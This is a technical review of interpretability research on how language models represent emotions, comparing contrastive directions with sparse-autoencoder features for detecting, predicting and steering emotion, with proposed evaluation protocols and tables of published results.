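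Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching that can be used to look for split features. They link a feature in a wide SAE to a feature in a narrower one when the cosine similarity between their decoder directions is above a threshold (0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for their Gemma 2 SAEs). Wide features that link to the same narrow feature are candidates for a split. To check, the researcher adds one of the wide features to the narrow SAE. If reconstruction gets worse, the narrow SAE already contained that feature's information, whereas an improvement means the feature is new.

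Some wide features link to several narrow ones. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has separate features for "blue" and "square", while a large one has a single feature for "blue square". Similarly, a wide feature for grief might combine narrow features for sadness and death. A link between the grief feature and the narrow sadness feature therefore doesn't prove that grief was split from sadness.

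### Emotion features in seven models

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, by Shu, Singh and ElSherief, provides the most detailed evidence on how SAEs divide emotions. They studied anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust in two Gemma 2 models, four Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their 9,870 short texts came from four datasets in which people had labelled their own emotions. After each text, the model had to complete a sentence naming the implied emotion, and the researchers compared its logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) for the six emotion words.

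Shu and colleagues selected features in four steps:

1. At the last token of the prompt, they ran SAEs for every layer. They discarded features that fired on fewer than 1% of the texts and kept, for each emotion, the 10% with the highest average activation.
2. They ablated each remaining feature and measured the change in the emotion's logit.
3. They kept features whose effects fell mainly on particular emotions, and removed those that affected all six about equally.
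4. They ranked the rest by effect and ablated growing groups of them, stopping where adding more features made little further difference.

On average this left 251 features per model and SAE, or about 3.3 per layer for each emotion. The per-layer number is the relevant one for a cosine because a contrastive direction belongs to one layer. If three perpendicular features contributed equally to that direction, each would have a cosine of at most 0.58 with it. Shu and colleagues also computed a contrastive direction for each emotion as a baseline for steering, but did not report its cosines with the features.

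The emotions differed considerably in how many features they needed. These are averages over 11 combinations of model and SAE, because Shu and colleagues tested each Gemma 3 model with two SAEs per layer:

| Emotion | Features across all layers | Average effect of one feature on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 |
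| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 |

Fear and surprise were concentrated in a few strong features, while disgust was spread over many weak ones. Disgust had more features than fear in all 11 combinations, and in 10 of them its features had weaker effects on average. Comparing a direction with a single feature would therefore probably underestimate agreement more for disgust than for fear.

Part of disgust's spread comes from features it shares with anger. Shu and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.12 for anger and disgust, the highest of any pair, and 0.05 for surprise and joy. In Gemma 2 2B it was 0.19 for anger and disgust, which works out to about 8 of anger's 13 features. The third selection step had already removed features that affected all emotions equally, so the full overlap is probably larger.

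The anger and disgust features also tended to fire on the same texts. Their average activations had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.30 for surprise and joy. The texts may account for some of this overlap, because each had only one label and, as Shu and colleagues acknowledge, a person who reports disgust may also be angry.

### Kinds of joy, disgust and sadness

Shu and colleagues then asked whether the many features for joy, sadness and disgust were redundant or responded to different things. They grouped the features' activation patterns with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of clusters, and read the texts that most strongly activated each cluster.

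In some models, joy split into social or experiential joy and joy about achievements or rewards. Disgust sometimes split into bodily disgust (e.g. eating a spoiled pistachio) and social disgust (e.g. detesting a fellow soldier's cruelty), and it split further in larger models. Sadness separated poorly, and most of its clusters centred on loss.

In the published examples, joy seems to divide less cleanly than disgust. The eight examples of social joy in Gemma 2 2B include visiting an aquarium with a boyfriend, but also winning a race, finishing a long hike with a sense of accomplishment, and winning a video game. The achievement cluster in Llama includes people watching their team win, which isn't really their own achievement. Bodily and social disgust are easier to tell apart, although one example classed as social, seeing someone spit in the street, could easily be bodily.

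Shu and colleagues judged the clusters by eye. K-means returns clusters whether or not the data contains any, and a reader can usually find a theme in eight short texts. A stronger test would be to have people who had not seen the clusters sort new texts into the proposed kinds, then check whether grouping the texts by feature activation gives the same result.

They also used dictionaries of only 16,000 features for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama, and they note that wider ones might show finer divisions. So sadness may have separated poorly because these dictionaries were too narrow to split it.

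### Does the split belong to the dictionary?

If the model itself distinguishes two kinds of joy, the division should still appear with a different SAE. The Gemma 3 results already provide one such check, because Shu and colleagues used SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection at two levels of sparsity. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the sparser SAEs have a target of about 10–20 active features per token, and the denser ones 60–150.

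| Model | Emotion features, sparser SAEs | Emotion features, denser SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 134 | 313 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 186 | 322 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 170 | 437 |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 161 | 518 |

The model and the texts were the same in each row, so the number of features evidently depends heavily on the SAE. The largest change was for fear in the 12B chat model, which rose from 20 features to 103 with the denser SAEs, almost as many as the 112 for disgust. The number of features for an emotion is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of that emotion the model distinguishes.

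The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets those weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features when trained with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

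Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a convincing label such as "joy at being accepted" doesn't show that the feature would appear again in an SAE trained from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 started from the same seed. The shared seed may partly explain why features recur across that collection, which weakens the merging test there.

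A feature found in one SAE can be missing from another even when the group of features it belongs to reappears there. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features in an SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Yet the unstable features from different seeds covered much the same region of activation space, which each SAE seemed to divide differently.

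Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds rarely agreed on those 20 but recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. If several kinds of sadness lay in one such plane, each SAE might return a different set of sadness features, while the group as a whole still matched the contrastive direction.

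This result could only partly explain a split emotion. In GPT-2, the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or prediction, and many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Shu and colleagues selected features for their strong effects on the answer, so theirs may be more stable than average, but they did not test SAEs from different seeds.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general features alongside specific ones. The first few thousand features must reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, and so must each larger set that includes them, up to the full dictionary. A general sadness feature therefore has to cover grief too, because the smaller sets must work without the specific grief feature further down the list.

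Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with sets of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. On the first-letter task, with an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, and the ordinary one needed three. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed slightly less of the variance, 70% compared with 72%.

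If an emotion appears as several features in an ordinary SAE but as one in a Matryoshka SAE for the same layer, the split probably came from the ordinary training method. The Matryoshka SAE's later, more specific features may still represent real kinds of the emotion. But Matryoshka training is itself biased toward general features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

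Gemma Scope 2 makes this comparison easier because its SAEs use Matryoshka training (Google DeepMind, 2025), so the Gemma 3 results of Shu and colleagues already come from nested dictionaries. Disgust still had more features than fear in all eight of those combinations, which suggests that its greater spread isn't just a side effect of ordinary SAE training. However, comparing these results with those from Gemma 2 doesn't isolate the effect of the SAEs, because the models also differ.

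### Real kinds, or one concept cut up?

When an emotion has one contrastive direction but several sparse-autoencoder features, the model may represent several distinct kinds of the emotion, which the contrastive direction averages together, or it may represent a single concept, which the autoencoder splits into several features.

If the first explanation is right, the direction depends on how much of each kind of the emotion the text contains. In the earlier example with grief and loneliness, an equal mixture gives a cosine of 0.87 with each feature. If 80% of the sad passages are about grief, the cosine is 0.98 with the grief feature and 0.65 with the loneliness feature. Two researchers could match "sadness" to different features only because their stories described different misfortunes.

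The second explanation fits the findings of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, which form curves or surfaces in the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can represent a whole curve with a few features that are always used together, or it can assign different features to different stretches of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to mix the two, and that several ways of dividing a curve can be equally valid. In their artificial data, allowing many features to be active at once produced redundant and less specific features. That could help explain why the denser SAEs gave so many more emotion features in Gemma 3.

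Sadness plausibly varies continuously too, from disappointment to despair, although Bhalla and colleagues did not test emotions. An SAE might have one feature for mild sadness and another for severe sadness, with no real boundary between them in the model. If so, the boundary should move in SAEs trained with other seeds, widths or sparsity levels, whereas a boundary between real kinds should stay in roughly the same place.

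The contrastive method can also help distinguish these explanations. For disgust, a researcher could compute one direction from passages about food and another from passages about people's behaviour, each time subtracting neutral passages from disgusted ones to remove most of the topic. If the cosine between the two directions is close to their split-half reliability, the model probably has one representation of disgust, which the dictionary has split by topic. If the cosine is much lower, and each direction matches its own feature better than the overall disgust direction does, the model probably represents the two kinds of disgust separately. Disgust seems the best candidate so far for having separate kinds, because its clusters were the clearest.

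## Testing which representation predicts emotional behaviour better

If a contrastive direction averages several kinds of sadness and a sparse-autoencoder feature covers only one, both may describe the model correctly, but one may predict its behaviour better than the other.

A representation of an emotion can be tested on how well it predicts the emotion in text the model reads, or the emotion or choice in what the model does next. In one of Anthropic's test prompts, a user feels great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol because the pain is gone. The text expresses relief, but the dose is life-threatening, so a sensible reply would express alarm. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active on this prompt than on the same prompt with 1,000 mg. Predicting the model's behaviour is the more important test here, because a feature for sad words could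 detect sad text well and still be useless for predicting the reply.

No published study appears to have compared contrastive directions with SAE features as predictors of emotional behaviour. The closest studies each cover one method. Sofroniew and colleagues related contrastive directions to Claude's choices and replies, while *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* related SAE features to the emotion word a model chooses after reading a text.

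### A fair comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which of 1,000 user messages will get a sad reply. A fair test would go as follows:

1. People, or a separate language model, rate the emotion of each reply without seeing any activations.
2. The researcher records the model's activation at the last token before the reply, at the layer the SAE was trained on.
3. The researcher divides the messages into training, validation and test sets, keeping each topic within one set, and collects a further test set from a different source.
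4. Every predictor learns from the same training labels. The researcher uses the validation set for all remaining choices, such as the feature and the threshold.
5. The researcher scores every predictor once on each test set.

At least five predictors are worth including:

| Predictor | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the contrastive direction | How well the difference of means predicts the reply |
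| Best single SAE feature | Whether one feature is enough |
| Linear classifier on a few features, such as 16 | Whether a small group does better |
| Linear classifier on all features | Whether the information is anywhere in the dictionary |
| Linear classifier on the raw activation | How much a linear method can extract without the SAE |

The comparison includes a raw-activation classifier because both other methods could miss something the model represents. In the speech model that Kuli studied, for example, a trained classifier could tell apart emotions whose directions were very similar.

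The classifier on all features has a useful relationship to the contrastive direction. Since an activation equals its SAE reconstruction plus an error, its dot product with v is

v · x = v · b + f₁(x)(v · d₁) + f₂(x)(v · d₂) + … + v · ε(x)

A linear classifier can therefore reproduce all of the projection except the last term, the part of the error that lies along v, by giving each feature i the weight v · dᵢ. If the projection still predicts better on test data, either that part of the error contains some of the emotion signal or the classifier has overfitted, which is easy with 16,384 inputs.

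An SAE with a good reconstruction score may still lose emotion signal. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But almost all of that variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the rest. That direction was nearly useless for classifying text. A classifier that used it alone averaged 39% accuracy across four tasks, including sentiment and emotion, compared with 86% for the full activation. Removing the direction from the activation made no real difference to accuracy.

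Using the same tokens for every predictor is just as important. With 20 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan got an average accuracy of 80.5% when they averaged the features over the text, but 71.5% when they used only its last token. Researchers who averaged for only one method could easily mistake this gap for a difference between the methods. To predict behaviour, they must also average only over tokens before the reply, or the predictor will be using the reply itself.

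The model's output provides another baseline. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tests whether projections onto emotion directions improve a prediction of sentiment that already uses the model's own preference between positive and negative answers, and repeats the test with random directions. For replies, the equivalent baseline would be a separate language model that guesses the reply's emotion from the user's message. If its guesses are as accurate as predictions from the activations, the researcher has learned little from the activations.

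The usual score for yes-or-no outcomes is AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). Correlation suits graded outcomes better, such as how sad a reply is. Either score needs a confidence interval, which the researcher can get by resampling whole topics, since messages on the same topic tend to get similar replies. The interval should be for the difference in score between two predictors on the same messages, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one predictor is reliably better.

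Some emotional behaviour is rare, so a researcher may have only a handful of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this problem in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using spam and dishonesty instead of emotion. With one to ten positive examples, training on hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of their five best methods by about 0.05. The researcher should therefore keep all the ordinary replies for training, even if only five replies are despairing.

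### How splitting affects a single feature

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 messages get a sad reply, and that the SAE has split sadness into features for grief, loneliness and disappointment. Each predictor either raises an alarm or doesn't:

| Predictor | Sad replies caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief feature | 30 | 2 | 94% | 30% | 0.65 |
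| Contrastive direction | 80 | 90 | 47% | 80% | 0.85 |
| Any of the three features | 75 | 6 | 93% | 75% | 0.87 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of sad replies caught. The grief feature is almost always right when it fires, but it misses the sad replies that have nothing to do with grief. The contrastive direction catches most kinds of sadness but also flags 90 messages that only resemble sad ones. For a yes-or-no alarm, AUROC is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2, which gives (1 + 0.30 − 0.002) / 2 = 0.65 for the grief feature.

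The three SAE features together predict sadness slightly better than the contrastive direction does, but the best single feature predicts it much worse. The splitting has weakened the single feature without removing the information from the dictionary, so a researcher who tested only that feature would underestimate how well the SAE predicts sadness.

The ranking also depends on how common sad replies are. If only 10 in 9,010 replies were sad, the contrastive direction would catch 8 of them and raise 900 false alarms, with a precision below 1%. The grief feature would catch 3 and raise 20 false alarms, with a precision of 13%. AUROC would be unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of sad replies. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is more useful to anyone who has to check every alarm.

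### What the emotion vectors predicted in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors could predict which tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They listed 64 activities in eight categories, such as helpful, neutral and unsafe, and had Claude choose between them in 4,032 pairings. From these choices they calculated an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

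In a separate prompt, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words that described the activity. The "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" vector at −0.74, so each accounted for about half of the variation in preference. With 64 activities, the standard 95% intervals are roughly 0.56 to 0.81 for "blissful" and −0.83 to −0.60 for "hostile".

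These correlations are strong, and they concern the model's choices rather than the emotion in a text. But the two vectors are examples chosen from a much larger set, so their correlations would probably be somewhat weaker on new activities. The activities also range from kindness to fraud, so anything that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones should predict the scores fairly well. A harder test would be whether "blissful" predicts Claude's preferences within a category, for example between two harmless tasks.

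In a second experiment, on the emotion of Claude's next reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as a user who is calm about chest pains. They measured the vectors at the punctuation that ends the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The activations at the colon therefore seem to reflect Claude's upcoming reply more than the user's message.

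Eight prompts is a small sample, and the same vectors measured both the predictor and the outcome. The result shows that the readings at the colon persist into the reply, but not that a person would recognise the predicted emotion there. The correlation also seems to pool several vectors. The "loving" vector, for example, rose at the colon on all eight prompts, and if it stayed high in every reply, it would raise a pooled correlation without distinguishing one reply from another. A comparison with SAE features would need an independent measure of the reply, so that neither method is scored against its own readings.

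### A classifier that failed on natural text

The emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a longer-lasting representation of a speaker's emotion that would stay active even while the speaker talked about something else. They generated dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion. In each dialogue, the character then expressed the emotion, hid it, chatted about a neutral topic, wrote a story, or discussed other people. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the emotion from the activations on the character's words.

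The classifier seemed to work on the held-out 10% of the data. Guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7% of the time. The classifier was right 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic, and 71–83% of the time in the other four conditions.

The researchers then ran it over a large collection of natural documents. Its activation was very low throughout, and the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They suggest that if Claude does represent a lasting emotional state, the representation may be nonlinear, or the model may store the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed.

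The held-out dialogues could not reveal this problem because they came from the same generator as the training dialogues. In a similar check, the documents that most strongly activated the ordinary emotion vectors did illustrate the right emotions. One possible reason for the difference is that a trained classifier has more freedom than a difference of means to exploit small regularities in its training text. But the classifier also had the harder task of finding emotions that the text didn't express, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods.

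### How well SAE features recognise concepts

There is much more evidence on how well these representations detect what a text contains, though little of it concerns emotion. The most direct comparison comes from the AxBench benchmark, where Wu and colleagues found that the difference of means and a trained linear classifier did not differ significantly in AUROC. Both did significantly better than SAE features chosen by their labels, but choosing the features with labelled examples closed most of the gap.

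Methods other than SAEs can also score highly on this benchmark. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides activations into regions around examples, using about a thousandth as many tokens as SAE training. Choosing one region per concept gave an average AUROC of 0.937 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE feature chosen in the same way.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest test of groups of features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE method, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. The competing methods, including a linear classifier and a small neural network, used the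 raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner who already had the competing methods would gain anything from adding the SAE. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data, which guards against trying many SAEs and reporting the luckiest. With plenty of data, an SAE method was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The SAE also gave no advantage when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and in a direct comparison it did worse than a linear classifier when some of the labels were wrong.

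How often SAE methods beat raw-activation methods depended on how much of the text each used. SAE methods won on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation methods also used the whole text, through a classifier that learns how much weight to give each token.

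The same pattern appears in two of the datasets that consist of tweets labelled for emotion. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the last token's raw activation | 0.787 | 0.710 |
| Best SAE method | 0.853 | 0.746 |
| Raw activations with learned token weights | 0.851 | 0.777 |

The SAE appears to detect both emotions better than the last-token classifier. It matches the stronger baseline on happiness but does worse on sadness. None of the scores is very high, which may be partly due to the labels. For example, one tweet labelled *not* happy describes feeling calm and eating something delicious.

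A single SAE feature might help when labels are poor, because SAEs are trained without labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often differed from the labels and was often correct when it did. On the mislabelled sentences, it did better than a classifier trained on the faulty labels. The same might happen with emotion labels, although SAEs had no such advantage when the researchers tested random label errors.

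Across eight datasets that tested new kinds of text, the ordinary linear classifier generally performed better than the SAE. For example, an SAE feature for living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. A grief feature that works on stories could similarly fail on chat messages, so the fair test above includes a second source of text.

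### Later work on SAE classifiers

Newer results mostly agree with Kantamneni and colleagues. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers trained on SAE features and on raw activations both averaged 92.21% accuracy across eight text datasets. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse description of each activation instead of using an encoder, reached 92.38%. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier SAEs on a smaller benchmark, but only marginally across the 113 datasets.

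Other researchers have reported that SAE features classify text better than raw activations do. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that such results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which features they keep, and which baseline they use. It warns against attributing the whole disagreement to any one of these differences.

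Delisle and Tan's results show how much accuracy can drop when only a few features are used. Across their four tasks and eight models, a single feature averaged 56–63% accuracy, 20 features 74–81%, 100 features 78–84%, and the full activation 79–86%. Emotion was the hardest task in every model, with 20 features reaching only 56–63%. They report full-activation accuracy only as an average over all four tasks, so the low emotion scores may be due to difficult texts rather than to using few features. Their SAEs were also trained on Wikipedia articles, which contain relatively little personal emotion.

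Contrastive directions don't classify emotion especially well either. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) assigned each Reddit comment to whichever of 27 emotion directions gave the highest reading, and counted the answer as correct if it matched any of the comment's labels. Accuracy with Qwen3-14B was 39.4%, compared with 8.2% for guessing. The study chose the layer that scored best on the same comments, so the true figure is probably a little lower. The 39.4% can't be compared with Delisle and Tan's 56–63%, because the texts, emotions and scoring rules differ.

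### When a feature predicts behaviour for the wrong reason

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used SAE features to predict a model's own behaviour, though not emotional behaviour. GPT-2 small had to complete 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another, supplying the recipient's name each time. It failed on 61 of them.

One SAE feature fired on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, for a precision of 93% and a recall of 69%. By itself, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839. A classifier trained on the 100 features that differed most between failures and successes reached 0.927, and a classifier trained on the raw activations reached 0.929. The feature ranking apparently used all 300 sentences, including the test sentences, which should have favoured the SAE classifier.

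In these sentences, the feature fired only when the object changing hands was "the keys", and its label on Neuronpedia concerned cryptographic keys. GPT-2 small happened to fail on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys", so the pattern looks just like that of a feature for one kind of failure. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated the sentences with other random seeds, "the keys" still caused failures, but this feature was the top predictor in only one of the five runs.

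Similarly, a feature for funerals could predict sad replies because most of the sad replies in the sample happen to concern funerals. Keeping all the funeral messages in one set, as in the fair test above, would expose this problem.

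## Testing which representation controls emotional behaviour better

A feature for funerals can predict sad replies without helping to produce them. Researchers can test whether it helps by steering, which changes the representation but leaves the user's message as it was. If the replies become sadder, the representation can influence sadness in the output. But comparing a contrastive direction with an SAE feature is fair only if the researcher steers equally strongly along both.

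### Matching the size of the push

The effect of steering depends on the length of the added vector. When Xie steered Gemma 2 9B to follow formatting instructions, the multiplier was 2 for contrastive directions and 200 for SAE features. Those multipliers alone don't show which added vectors were longer. The length of a contrastive direction is the distance between two averages, which depends on the text, while the length of a decoder direction depends on the SAE's training.

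Decoder directions can also differ in length within one SAE. Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 and the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), and another has an activation of 1 and the decoder direction (3.2, 2.4). Both contribute (3.2, 2.4) to the reconstruction. Both also incur the same sparsity penalty, because the training formula given earlier multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so training does not favour either. But a researcher who adds five times each decoder direction adds (4, 3) for the first feature and (16, 12) for the second. The second would appear to control the model better only because the added vector was four times as long.

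Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added the unscaled decoder direction of each of 300 features to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The length of the decoder direction had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the magnitude of the intervention.

The remedy is to rescale every direction to length 1 and set the push as a fraction of the model's typical activation:

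new activation = x + s × R × u

Here u is the rescaled direction, R is the average length of the activations at that layer on ordinary text, and s is the steering strength. If R is 100, a strength of 0.1 adds a vector of length 10, whichever method produced the direction. Sofroniew and colleagues report their strengths this way.

Fixing a feature at a chosen value breaks the match, because the amount added then varies from token to token. Setting a feature to 10 adds 6 units where its value was 4, adds 10 where it was 0, and subtracts 5 where it was 15. Researchers who edit feature values should add the SAE's reconstruction error back, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. Otherwise the imperfect reconstruction damages the model in the SAE condition only.

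Steering vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) instead scaled each vector until it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5 when preparing the training data for their method.

Comparing the methods at equal strength can favour a different one than comparing them at equal fluency. Suppose that at a strength of 0.10, a contrastive direction makes 60% of replies sad and leaves 90% fluent, while an SAE feature makes 40% sad and leaves 97% fluent. At 0.15, the feature makes 65% sad and leaves 90% fluent. The contrastive direction makes more replies sad when both are applied at 0.10, but the feature makes more sad when both leave 90% fluent. A study should therefore report the results for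 every strength it tests.

### A steering protocol

A full comparison could go as follows:

1. Take the contrastive direction and the SAE from the same layer of the same model, and choose the features on separate text. Compare the contrastive direction, the best single feature, a weighted sum of several features, and a prompt that simply asks for the emotion.
2. Scale every vector to the same fraction of R, and add it at the same tokens.
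3. Try a range of strengths, from no visible effect to broken text. Choose each vector's best strength on one set of prompts and report its scores on another.
4. Have people, or a separate language model, rate every reply for fluency and for every emotion in the study, without knowing which vector produced it.
5. Repeat the test with about 50 random vectors of each kind: random directions, directions computed from shuffled labels, and randomly chosen SAE features.
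6. Subtract or ablate each representation on prompts that normally produce the emotion, and check whether the emotion fades.

The ratings for other emotions measure side effects. If a direction raises sadness by 3 points on a 10-point scale and fear by 2.5, it mostly controls unpleasantness. A feature that raises sadness by 2 points and fear by 0.2 is weaker but much more specific to sadness.

The prompts need to vary because the same push can have different effects in different contexts. For each feature, Duan compared the change in the model's output scores in each context with the average change. The absolute cosine between the two averaged 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, depending on the group of features, and about 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan used small pushes on encyclopedia text, and strong emotional steering may be more consistent.

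Steering can also test the earlier decomposition of a contrastive direction into feature contributions and reconstruction error. The researcher adds the features' part and the error separately, multiplying both by the same number to preserve their relative lengths. If the features' part makes the replies sad and the error does not, the dictionary captures the part of the direction that affects behaviour, even if no single feature has a high cosine similarity with the direction.

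### Anger and love in open-ended text

Chalnev and colleagues provide the closest thing to a head-to-head test on emotional writing. They steered two base Gemma 2 models towards nine targets, including anger, love, weddings and London, while the model continued the words "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated whether each continuation met the target and whether it was coherent. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them, so a vector that produces furious nonsense scores poorly. These are the scores at each vector's best strength:

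| Target | Model | Contrastive direction | SAE decoder direction | SAE-targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Anger | Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Love | Gemma 2 2B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Love | Gemma 2 9B | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Average of nine | Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Average of nine | Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

For both anger and love, the contrastive direction scored about two to three times as high as the decoder direction. The decoder direction did better for weddings and for praise in both models, so single features are not always worse. Feature splitting may affect anger and love more than it affects weddings, but two emotions are too few to establish that.

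The last column of the table combines the two approaches. Chalnev and colleagues noticed that adding a feature's decoder direction often doesn't produce text that activates the same feature. For example, one feature fires on the month in phrases like "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write years. Similarly, steering with a feature that fires when a user is sad might make the model write something comforting.

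To find vectors with the intended effect, they steered Gemma 2 2B with 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE and generated text with each. They then measured how much the text changed the average activation of every feature in a smaller SAE, and fitted a linear formula to the results:

predicted changes = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, M has one column for each feature, and b is the change that steering tends to cause whatever the vector. To produce more of feature j, they steer with

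s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction that should raise feature j the most, and the second counteracts the general effects of steering.

In Gemma 2 2B, this tripled the anger score from 0.08 to 0.24. A feature can be a good target even if its decoder direction steers poorly, so a weak result from that direction is poor evidence that the dictionary lacks a feature for the emotion.

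However, part of the improvement may be unrelated to emotion. Steering with the second term alone raised the coherence score from 0.64 to 0.72. Chalnev and colleagues suspect the increase might be an artefact, because the term also made the model write more proper nouns, which may have raised the judge's scores. Subtracting the same term from the contrastive direction would make the comparison fairer.

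### Emotional speech

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* compares the two methods in IndexTTS2, a speech generator built around a language model. The contrastive direction comes from comparing emotional speech with neutral speech. The sparse vector is the sum of six features' decoder directions, each of length 1. The researchers chose features that fire in more of the emotional recordings than the neutral ones, using the same sentences and voices for both. A third vector is the sum of six random features.

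A separate speech model measured how closely the output resembled real recordings of the emotion. The researchers also counted the words that a transcription system got wrong:

| Vector | Measure | Anger | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected features | Similarity | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Contrastive direction | Similarity | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| Six random features | Similarity | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 |
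| Six selected features | Word errors | 0.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Contrastive direction | Word errors | 0.1% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Six random features | Word errors | 1.4% | 6.0% | 1.7% |

The selected features and the contrastive direction are almost tied on similarity. But random features also come close, especially for anger, so the similarity score may not be sensitive enough to tell good steering vectors from random ones. In the opposite test, which turned sad speech neutral, random features scored 0.939, compared with 0.941 for the selected features and 0.933 for the contrastive direction.

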